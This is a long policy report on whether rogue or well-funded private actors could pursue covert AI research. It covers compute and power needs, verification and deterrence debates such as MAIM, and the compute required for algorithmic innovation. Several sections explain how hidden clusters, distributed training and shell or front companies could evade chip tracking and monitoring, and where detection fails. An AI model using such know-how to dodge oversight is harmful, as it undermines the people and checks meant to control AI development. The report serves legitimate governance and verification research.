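# Could a well-funded rogue actor pursue AI research in secret?

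## What a covert AI programme would be and what it would need

A covert AI programme is organised AI research, or AI-assisted work on another dangerous technology, whose organisers deliberately hide its existence, purpose or owner from the authorities. States have long run secret research and looked for secret weapons work elsewhere. A newer question is whether a rich private or semi-private actor could do the same with AI, perhaps through companies in several countries and staff who never meet the person paying them. This is a practical question because companies sell AI chips, cloud providers rent them out, and anyone can download a capable model. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) works out how covert training by "private but well-funded actors" would look from the electricity grid.

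What a covert programme needs depends largely on what the actor wants to do. One chip is enough to run a downloaded model, but training a model that competes with the best takes tens of thousands of chips.

Intelligence agencies distinguish covert operations, which hide the sponsor but not necessarily the activity, from clandestine operations, which hide the activity itself. NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, and the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) both make this distinction. Here, "covert programme" includes both kinds, as well as programmes with a hidden purpose, such as a company that openly runs a data centre but lies about what it computes. In practice, a programme can hide one of these things without hiding the others. For example, a large building full of chips is hard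 to conceal, but its owner may still stay hidden behind a company name.

### The actors

A rogue actor is a person, company, sect, criminal network or deniable state proxy that pursues work governments would stop if they knew about it. Most such actors fit the definition of a "non-State actor" in Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council's 2004 decision on weapons of mass destruction. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* gives that definition as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

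The main thing a private actor lacks, compared with a state, is legal authority. A state can make its own secrecy legal at home. In the United States, the President authorises covert action in a written finding and notifies Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. A state also controls its territory and airspace. It can refuse overflight to surveillance aircraft, although satellites need no permission (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). It may even have a hidden source of electricity, since naval reactors already reach the output a very large data centre would need (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Every building a private actor uses stands on some state's territory, and that state's police can get a warrant to search it.

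The private actors differ in their resources and constraints. A wealthy individual comes closest to a state in money, at least for modest programmes, but has only the legal protections of any property owner. A sect has donations and, more unusually, members who may work and keep silent out of belief. Its land may be private, but it is not sovereign. Criminal networks have cash and smuggling routes, but they must launder the cash before a reputable seller will take it. A sanctioned firm may have good engineers, a real business and a friendly home government, but foreign suppliers and banks cannot lawfully deal with it. A deniable proxy uses its sponsor's money and sometimes its shelter, on the understanding that the sponsor will disown it if it is exposed.

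The best evidence on which of these actors is most likely comes from the financing of weapons programmes, and it weakly suggests that a state proxy is a more realistic case than a lone billionaire. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, surveyed its worldwide network of member countries for *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025). They named state-sponsored and state-affiliated actors as the main threat. Iran has used armed proxies and criminal organisations to soften the effect of sanctions, and North Korea has used the transport routes of organised crime. FATF found few examples of non-state actors using the financial system for such weapons, but nearly half the countries that answered had not verified whether they were vulnerable, so the lack of examples may partly reflect a failure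 to look.

Writers on AI agreements have written little about rich private actors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists the likely violators of a future ban as secret state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics with few resources. A billionaire or a well-funded sect falls between the state and the academic, with more money than a university group but no government to provide cover.

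### The inputs

According to Scher, AI progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data. Compute means chips and the electricity to run them. A covert programme would also need skilled people and would probably start from somebody else's finished model.

No private group can make its own advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten count only three makers of the fast memory used alongside them. The actor therefore has to buy, rent or steal chips.

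Two units describe how much computing a programme has. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The two are easy to confuse, and proposed rules use both. They are related by a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Computing speed is commonly measured against the Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centres. At full speed, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 8.5 × 10^19 operations (FLOP) a day. Twenty thousand of them running at that speed without pause for two years would perform a little over 10^27 FLOP. Parshall also estimates that 20,000 of these chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years, and calls the assumptions generous to the evader. For comparison, Epoch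 AI, a non-profit institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it. The conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* is a chip's theoretical 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The unit is a little crude because it leaves out memory, and a cluster needs enough memory to hold the model it trains. Parshall's test case, a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore caps unregistered clusters by memory as well as speed.

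A covert programme's power needs would depend on its chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the server's processors, fans and power conversion use more, as does cooling. Parshall estimates about 1 kilowatt per chip at the wall and 1.6 with cooling, so 16 chips would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as twenty American households. Other estimates differ mainly in what they count. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 1 kilowatt per chip, while Scher and Thiergart work from Nvidia's server rating and get about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Parshall estimates that the most efficient liquid-cooled servers, which use newer chips, need roughly half the electricity for the same computing capacity, but they also need specialised cooling equipment.

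Most AI research still needs both experts and chips. Scher estimates that there are plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier AI, and considers the skill to push the frontier rare. If AI systems come to do the research themselves, Scher expects chips alone to be enough. A covert programme would then no longer need human researchers, who are its most likely source of leaks.

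Algorithms and data leave hardly any physical trace. An algorithmic secret may be small enough for one employee to carry away, and published methods are perhaps several months behind the best private ones. Data includes text and the practice environments in which models learn tasks by trial and error. An actor can skip most of this work by starting from an open-weight model, which its maker has already paid to train and whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's involvement.

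### Three sizes of aim

The table sets out three sizes of programme. The power figures are calculated from Parshall's figure of 1.6 kilowatts per chip. The housing for the small and middle programmes is based on Koopmanschap and Barten, and the housing for the large programme is based on Parshall.

| Aim | The work | H100-equivalents | Power, with cooling | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Adapting or using existing models for dangerous work | 1 to about 100 | 1.6 to about 160 kW | A room, or at most a 12-metre container |
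| Middle | Researching new algorithms | Tens to about 1,000 | Tens of kW to about 1.6 MW | A modest commercial building with ordinary chillers |
| Large | Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands and more | About 32 MW for 20,000 | At least 5,000 square metres for 20,000 |

An actor with the small aim retrains an existing model on specialised material, or uses one unmodified as an assistant for work on weapons or cyberattacks. The activity the model supports, such as laboratory work, will usually be harder to carry out and to hide than the computing.

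The middle aim overlaps with the small one in hardware, and fifty chips in a rented unit could serve either, but the middle aim also needs staff who can come up with ideas. At the lower end of its range, the work may need few chips. Scher cites an analysis in which about half of the innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The upper end is less certain, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a team that wants to know whether its ideas hold up will keep wanting more chips.

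The standard for the large aim, a frontier model, keeps rising, because such a model is by definition among the most capable in existence. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A programme short of chips can't make up for the shortage by training for longer, because a run that lasts too long is overtaken by a later one with better hardware and methods. Parshall puts the longest run worth starting at about two years if an agreement had slowed progress. At present rates the limit would be shorter.

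The leading companies are far above the entry level in the table. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025 ranging from about 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI. A hidden rival would need somewhat less, because about half of OpenAI's computing that year went to serving users, which a covert programme would not have to do. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply, which leaves plenty of capacity elsewhere.

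### Secret, private and illegal work

A rich person who wants to do AI research mostly has no need to hide. Prometheus, a company that Jeff Bezos co-founded, shows how much can lawfully be kept private. *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $12 billion from backers including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock to build an "artificial general engineer" for physical products. A Ukrainian news report, *«Прометей» Джеффа Безоса залучає 12 мільярдів доларів на створення «штучного інженера-генерала»* (Сизов, 2026), says that it has 150 staff in San Francisco, London and Zurich and does not disclose the details of what it has built. Keeping results from competitors in this way is ordinary commercial confidentiality, and the company's existence, founders, backers and general purpose are all public.

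Secrecy and illegality are separate. A government's classified research can be lawful, and someone might break a research ban openly. Scher expects that some violators would publish their findings online out of conviction. The covert programmes considered here are those whose organisers hide because exposure would end the work.

Most AI research needs no licence, though a few jurisdictions impose disclosure duties on the largest developers. Some proposed international agreements would require a licence for training above a compute threshold, or ban it outright. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight such proposals. Four include specific thresholds, and their outright limits on a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Until governments adopt such rules, a company can quietly and lawfully hire researchers, buy chips wherever their sale is legal, and train any model it wants.

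An actor would have to hide an AI programme in four situations. First, the chips may be under export control, so the seller cannot lawfully ship them to the real buyer or destination. Second, the owner may be under sanctions, which make even an ordinary purchase a problem. Third, the purpose may be criminal. According to the United Nations, Resolution 1540 obliges every state to outlaw nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work by non-state actors, including attempts, assistance and finance, so an actor who used a lawfully downloaded model for such work would still have a crime to hide. Fourth, a future agreement may forbid the research itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would require registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which would cover much of the middle aim and all of the large one. Scher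 guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Anyone who continued would have far less legitimate work to blend in with.

Where no general ban applies, a sensible rogue actor would do most of the work openly and hide only what it needed to, often the owner's name. The usual tools are shell companies, which have no real business and are used to hold money or make purchases, and front companies, whose apparently real business hides another purpose. The beneficial owner, the person who really controls or profits from these companies, may not appear in their records, because a nominee (a relative, an associate or a paid professional) signs as director or shareholder. A supplier then deals with the front company and a bank with the shell, and an investigator may need records from several countries to trace the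 whole chain. A handler similarly hides the owner from staff, by recruiting, instructing and paying them on behalf of someone they may never meet.

Such arrangements work often enough to worry the authorities. FATF (2025) rated only 16 per cent of assessed countries as highly or substantially effective at enforcing UN financial sanctions against weapons proliferation. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group, an international network of financial intelligence units, analysed 106 cases and found nominees in a large majority of them. About half of the lawyers, accountants and company agents involved were complicit, so a scheme can use professionals who do not know what they are part of. Only four reported anything suspicious. But these are the cases that came to light, and in most of them the owner had kept some direct control instead of leaving everything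 to intermediaries. Direct control would be harder to avoid in research than in money laundering, because hidden money can sit in an account for years without instructions, while a research programme needs someone to keep deciding what to try next.

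## The four main answers and where they part

Writers on secret AI projects give four main answers to whether one could succeed. Some expect the authorities to find it, or expect it to fall too far behind to matter. Others think a small project could stay hidden, and that small projects can do more every year. People who study secret weapons programmes tend to say that money buys equipment but that secret organisations do poor research. Some worry more about well-known AI companies, which can lawfully keep their strongest systems to themselves. Most of the writers on AI were considering states that might cheat on an agreement, so their arguments need some adjusting to apply to a billionaire or a sect.

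### A secret project would be found or fall behind

The argument starts with chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms, and that other hardware performs much worse. Because only a few factories make advanced chips, a government could in principle track each new one from the factory. Tens of thousands of chips in one place also need a large building, a heavy power supply and staff, any of whom might talk. The argument also assumes that computing power drives progress, so a project small enough to avoid attention would keep falling further behind the leading companies.

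Much of *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, depends on this argument. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all kinds of thinking, from 2030 to 2040. The deal would fail if one side could secretly carry on. Kokotajlo's answer, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise it, is that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes searching customer records for chips outside those sites. The group does not expect to find everything, and estimates that a well-run Chinese state effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear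 proof, according to *Additional research for Plan A* and the discussion beneath it. Many on the team had different intuitions, however, and the group remains quite uncertain.

Whether a hidden project falls behind also depends on how fast everyone else progresses. If an agreement stopped all open progress, even a slow secret project would eventually catch up. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this by letting legitimate computing power keep growing while governments hold back new algorithms, which, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. One reader asked what would stop a secret team from working out the forbidden algorithms for itself, a fair question because many past innovations needed few chips. A project that is well behind can also still be dangerous. If it trails the frontier by three years, it can do whatever the best models did three years ago, which may be enough for someone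 who wants a weapon, though not for someone trying to win a race.

Research on verification supports the case for discovery only indirectly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and set out six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large-scale AI work: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume a harder case, in which developers can spread training over many small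 data centres with little loss. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

Neither group claims that the authorities would find a hidden project now. A sensor or an interception device works only where someone has installed it, so the search for an undeclared site would rely heavily on informants, interviews and spying. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Harack and colleagues think that a state watching from outside can see another's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably learn what the chips compute. A private actor is weaker than the states both groups had in mind, because it can't turn away the police as a state can turn away foreign inspectors.

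### Deterrence when rivals can see each other

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, build a theory of deterrence on the belief that large AI projects are visible. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It has three premises:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state.
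2. Its rivals would see the project coming, through espionage and because satellites can easily spot the data centres.
3. Those rivals could disable the project, by cyberattack or by striking the data centres.

States would hold back because they would expect sabotage if they tried to get far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is too lax to keep their secrets from a capable state. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), think this arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and sabotage enough of it. They suggest more monitoring and less AI infrastructure, so that anyone who cheated would need longer to reach a dangerous capability.

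The main objection is that rivals can't see as much as the theory requires. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes four problems. Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. The work is spread over many companies and sites. Spying could itself provoke a conflict, partly because an agent who monitors a rival's project can also steal from it. Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and take it for a bid for superintelligence, or might miss a new model design that puts China ahead.

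Arnold's example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 and cost considerably less than comparable American models. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point also questions whether great powers have a clear view of each other's progress. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that it is unclear which developments should trigger sabotage, and that sabotage might not stop a rival's progress anyway.

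Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their proposals. They propose more transparency, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspection of data centres. They also say that most projections give rivals months or years to react, and that a threat can deter even when nobody has said exactly what would trigger it. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence, but it treats good visibility as something governments still have to build, whereas the original theory made it sound as if they largely had it already.

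DeepSeek is a slightly misleading example for covert programmes, because it was a known company that released its models openly, and observers misjudged the quality of its work. Finding a project that nobody has heard of is a different problem, and MAIM does not address it for private actors. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for states, but for rogue actors they propose restricting access to chips. That makes sense, since threatening to sabotage a project works only if you know who runs it.

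### A small project could stay hidden

Those who think a covert project could survive mostly accept what the verification researchers say about very large sites. They argue that a project's size is what makes it detectable, and that the size needed for dangerous work keeps shrinking. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, finding chips that are already hidden, and preventing misuse of the chips that inspectors know about. They ask how well each job could be done if a violation needed less and less computing.

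Chip tracking holds up fairly well against small clusters, because inspectors follow each chip separately and the size of the final cluster hardly matters. Control of known chips also holds up, since inspectors can switch off a site they don't trust. The search for hidden chips does not hold up, because a small site has fewer employees, a lower public profile and less unusual cooling equipment, and far more ordinary buildings look like it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get much harder below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, though they say this number comes from a single open study and intelligence agencies may do better.

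They give two reasons why the necessary size is falling. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Better chips and methods for training over slow connections let the same amount of computing fit into smaller or scattered sites, and perhaps run on consumer graphics cards. A compute threshold that covers all dangerous work this year may therefore miss some later, and a government that keeps lowering the threshold ends up looking for sites it is unlikely to find.

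Scher applies the argument to projects as small as a single server. Scher calls the handful of chips that sufficed for many past innovations "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. AI systems make the authorities' job harder because a hidden team can copy them freely and run them on relatively few chips. Scher therefore ranks secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying a research ban.

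But small experiments don't reliably predict the results of large ones. Scher cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the benefit of several of the most important innovations differs between small and large training runs. A team that finds a good idea will also want a much larger cluster to exploit it. Under an agreement, the largest clusters would be monitored, and Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code there for unfamiliar methods. They could then catch a secret team when it tried to use its results, even if they had missed the research. They would not catch a team that settled for what it could do on a small cluster.

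### Secret organisations do poor research

People who study clandestine weapons programmes tend to give less weight to equipment. They argue that research depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn from practice and from colleagues and that written instructions don't convey. Secrecy hinders this learning. It usually brings compartmentalisation, where each person knows only what their own part of the work requires, so people who could spot each other's mistakes never discuss their work. A secret organisation can hire only those who accept secrecy or who don't know what they are working on. It can't show its results to outside experts, and a patron without scientific training may not notice that the work is making no progress. An actor could therefore buy everything it needed and get little for the money, as some well-funded weapons programmes did.

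Scher has similar expectations for AI, but bases them on how a research ban might work rather than on the history of weapons. Scher expects rogue academics and other researchers with few resources to make slow progress, if any, unless they stumble on a new approach. If researchers faced prison, fewer would take part and investors would withdraw. Scher also notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, and that investigators with a search warrant can find those records. A cautious organiser might forbid note-taking, but that would make the research worse.

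The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample, since it produced the first atomic bombs in secret. Kokotajlo writes in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the project worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, and failed to stay hidden from the Soviet Union. Secrecy clearly did not ruin the science, but the project had a wartime government behind it and could recruit some of the world's best physicists, advantages no private actor has.

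The argument is also weaker for AI than for weapons. An open-weight model contains much of its makers' skill, and a researcher can often test an idea on a small model within hours, without a laboratory or rare materials. AI systems can also answer some of the questions a newcomer would otherwise ask an experienced colleague. The history of weapons programmes is probably a better guide to the laboratory work that an actor with a small aim might want AI to help with. That history should also apply to a team with the middle aim, which needs original ideas and good judgement about which to pursue, at least until AI systems can supply those too.

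### Known companies can keep bigger secrets lawfully

Kokotajlo's main concern is with well-known companies. They already own the chips, employ the researchers and have ordinary commercial reasons for confidentiality, so they don't need front companies. He guesses that a company typically announces a new frontier capability three to nine months after first achieving it. He predicts that a company would try to keep AGI (AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task) secret for longer, while using it to build still stronger systems. The company's leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

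The secret would also become easier to keep. Kokotajlo compares such a project with Google's Dragonfly, a planned search engine for China, and Maven, a Pentagon project on drone footage. AGI would do much of the research, so fewer people would know about the project than knew about those two. Kokotajlo also expects the leaders to tell the White House early. If they did not, a whistleblower might get the project shut down, but would look like a traitor once the President shared the secret.

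The danger in this case is that very few people would be checking the work. A few dozen might judge whether the new systems were safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on. They could lose control of the system if they made a mistake, and would have enormous power over everyone else if they succeeded. Kokotajlo used to think openness would make matters worse by encouraging a race, but now believes that the race is happening anyway and that China's government would find out through spying even if the American public did not. He concedes in a footnote that secret training might turn out to be impractical, for example if AGI had to learn from millions of customer interactions.

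The proposed remedy is disclosure. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test results once their systems pass a set level, to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and to publish their reasons for thinking those models safe. Companies used to be more open in some of these ways. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed research in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues for going further, partly because full openness would make it harder for a company to build hidden loyalties into a model that governments rely on. But full openness would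 also destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China, so the METR writer expects to settle for outside auditing.

This position also involves a judgement about the harm that searching for unknown actors could do. Small clusters are so hard to find that a thorough search would reach into universities, small firms and private homes. Scher warns that governments could misuse these search powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing partly for this reason. Disclosure rules for a few known companies would be much less intrusive, but they would do nothing about a hidden actor, so they are preferable only if hidden actors can't do comparable harm.

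### How far the answers conflict

The answers conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern projects of different sizes. Those who expect a secret project to be discovered have in mind one that trains a frontier model. Koopmanschap and Barten largely agree with them about the biggest sites, but say nobody can rule out a site of some tens of thousands of chips whose owner works hard to hide it. A private actor has a worse chance than a state of hiding a site that size, because it would have to get the chips past export controls or some future tracking system and then keep a large staff quiet without a government's protection.

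None of these writers shows that the authorities would notice the computing needed for the small aim. Baker and colleagues leave it out, and Harack and colleagues want to cover small data centres but would need the owners' cooperation. The disagreement here is about whether an actor with a downloaded model and a few chips could do serious harm, which depends more on laboratory skills or the target's defences than on computing.

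The answer is less clear for the middle aim, research into new algorithms. A team with a few hundred chips could probably keep its equipment hidden, but it might also achieve very little. People can sound alarmed or reassuring depending on which of these points they stress, and both views could be right about the same team. The reassuring point becomes much weaker if AI systems become good enough to replace most of the researchers.

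The answers conflict over openness. Scher wants companies to guard their algorithms and data so that secret projects can't use them, while Kokotajlo and Noahpinion want companies to reveal more so that outsiders can check them. Publishing a training method would help both the outsiders and the secret projects. Kokotajlo suggests a compromise: tell the public what the systems can do and let scientists study them, but keep the models' parameters away from terrorists. That would probably satisfy most of Scher's concern, since knowing what a model can do helps a rival much less than knowing how it was trained. Noahpinion's proposal to publish more of the science is harder to reconcile with keeping algorithms secret.

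What remains is a set of factual disagreements:

- How quickly is the computing needed for a given dangerous capability falling, and do results from small clusters hold at larger scale? Fast progress favours those who think a small project could matter.
- Can a private buyer obtain thousands of advanced chips, or rent them, without anyone learning who is behind the purchase? The case for discovery is much weaker if the answer is yes.
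- How small a site can the authorities actually find? The published estimates rest on little evidence, and intelligence agencies do not say what they can see.
- How much worse is research when the people doing it can't talk freely or don't know its purpose, and how much of their work can AI now do?
- How many people would have to know the truth, and how long would it be before one of them talked?
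- How far ahead of their public models are the systems that known companies keep to themselves, and could a small hidden project do as much damage as one of those?

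## How much computing power the research would need

What a secret team could achieve depends on whether it only has to invent a new training method or must also show that it works in a large model, and on how quickly computing power gets cheaper.

### What past innovations required

Scher's figure of eight H100-equivalents comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which traced the innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their makers published detailed accounts of the training. Barnett listed 36 improvements to pre-training, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each improvement, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the chips.

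The table gives five examples. The last column is based on an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each H100, about 40 per cent of the chip's full speed.

| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Chips used, in H100s | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of current language models | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | Less than 0.1 | 3.5 hours |
| PTD-P, a way to split training across many chips | 2021 | Negligible | About 480 | Too few chips to test it |
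| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing model size against data | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | Not reported | About a year |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do part of the Transformer's arithmetic | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | About 2.6 | Two days |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several words at once | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | Not reported | Nearly four years |

About half of the 36 innovations took at most roughly 10^21 FLOP, and Barnett finds that about half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

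That half is an average over a decade, and recent work has used more computing power. Of the eight entries from 2024, seven used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take eight H100s at least seven months. The share that fits on eight H100s may also be lower than half because Barnett could work out the chip speed for only 23 of the 36 entries, and ten of the missing 13 used more than 10^22 FLOP. Barnett estimates that the FLOP used for a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the chip speed about 2.1-fold. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, which is the top of the range for the middle aim.

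The estimates could be too low, because papers rarely report failed experiments and later teams often used much more computing power to confirm that an idea worked at scale. They could also be too high, because researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly, and a team with only eight chips would stop unpromising experiments sooner.

### What small experiments miss

Barnett counts every innovation equally, although some mattered far more than others. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much each one contributed. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of language model performance by a factor of 22,000. They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much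 more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested gave a gain of less than tenfold. With published estimates for the ones they could not test, the total was still below a hundredfold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If the trend continues to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their benchmark for a notable model in 2023, the Transformer's advantage is about 350-fold. The Chinchilla rule multiplies the gain by a further 3.7 at that scale. Together, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

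This is a long extrapolation from small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the results are extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data, and the original estimate is 6.5 times their reconstructed total of 3,360. But people who train large models report the same pattern. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

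Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress much, while Gundlach and colleagues think they might slow it substantially. Both could be right about the history, because the two most important innovations needed very different amounts of computing. Researchers developed the Transformer on a single machine with eight chips that together had less than a tenth of an H100's speed. Finding the Chinchilla rule took about 10^23 FLOP. It corrected an earlier rule that was wrong partly because the researchers who found it had worked with small models. The two rules give similar results at the sizes those researchers tested and diverge at larger ones, so a team limited to the smaller sizes would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

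A small secret team may therefore have a good idea but lack the computing power to tell that it is good. The team could waste months on a method that fails in larger models, or discard one that would have worked. The leading companies can test far more ideas. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site at the time could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. If a discovery leaked and its benefits grew with scale, these companies would also gain more from it than the team that made it.

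Still, the "small" runs in these experiments are much smaller than any a funded team would use. A single H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in 25 seconds, and eight of them reach 1.3 × 10^22 in about seven weeks. A team with eight modern chips could therefore have seen most of the Transformer's advantage. It would have more trouble with future methods whose benefits appear only at, say, 10^25 FLOP, and it is unclear how many such methods exist.

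A team could also choose problems that suit its hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of computing power might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This would help an actor build a capable small model for a particular task, but would not help much in overtaking the frontier.

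Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, may be the most promising area for a small team. Epoch AI notes that teaching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to reason step by step would probably have been futile, because the method only works well in much larger models. A secret team can now download a large model and try such methods without paying for the pre-training. Epoch AI reports that the first reasoning models gained about as much on some tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Barnett's count may understate what a small team could do because it excludes post-training, which in 2025 generally used much less computing power than pre-training. That advantage will shrink if the best post-training methods come to need large clusters too.

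### From chips to training runs

At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 1,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take them 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

| Size of run | 8 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | About 4 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1 year | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 years | 29 days | 3 days |
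| 10^25 FLOP | 99 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 990 years | 8 years | 290 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 9,900 years | 79 years | 8 years |
| Approximate cost | $280,000 to $400,000 | $35 to $50 million | $350 to $500 million |

The lower costs assume $35,000 a chip, based on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which puts the hardware of the Colossus cluster in Memphis at $7 billion for 200,000 chips. The higher costs assume about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, including the facility, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $35 billion for an Anthropic and Amazon data centre with the capacity of 700,000 H100s. Both are prices for companies that buy openly and in bulk, and neither includes electricity or salaries.

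DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on the assumed speed. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the training took 2.788 million chip-hours, so it would have lasted about eight weeks. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Dividing that total by V3's chip-hours gives about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. This is slightly too high, because R1's total includes some later training that V3's chip-hours don't.

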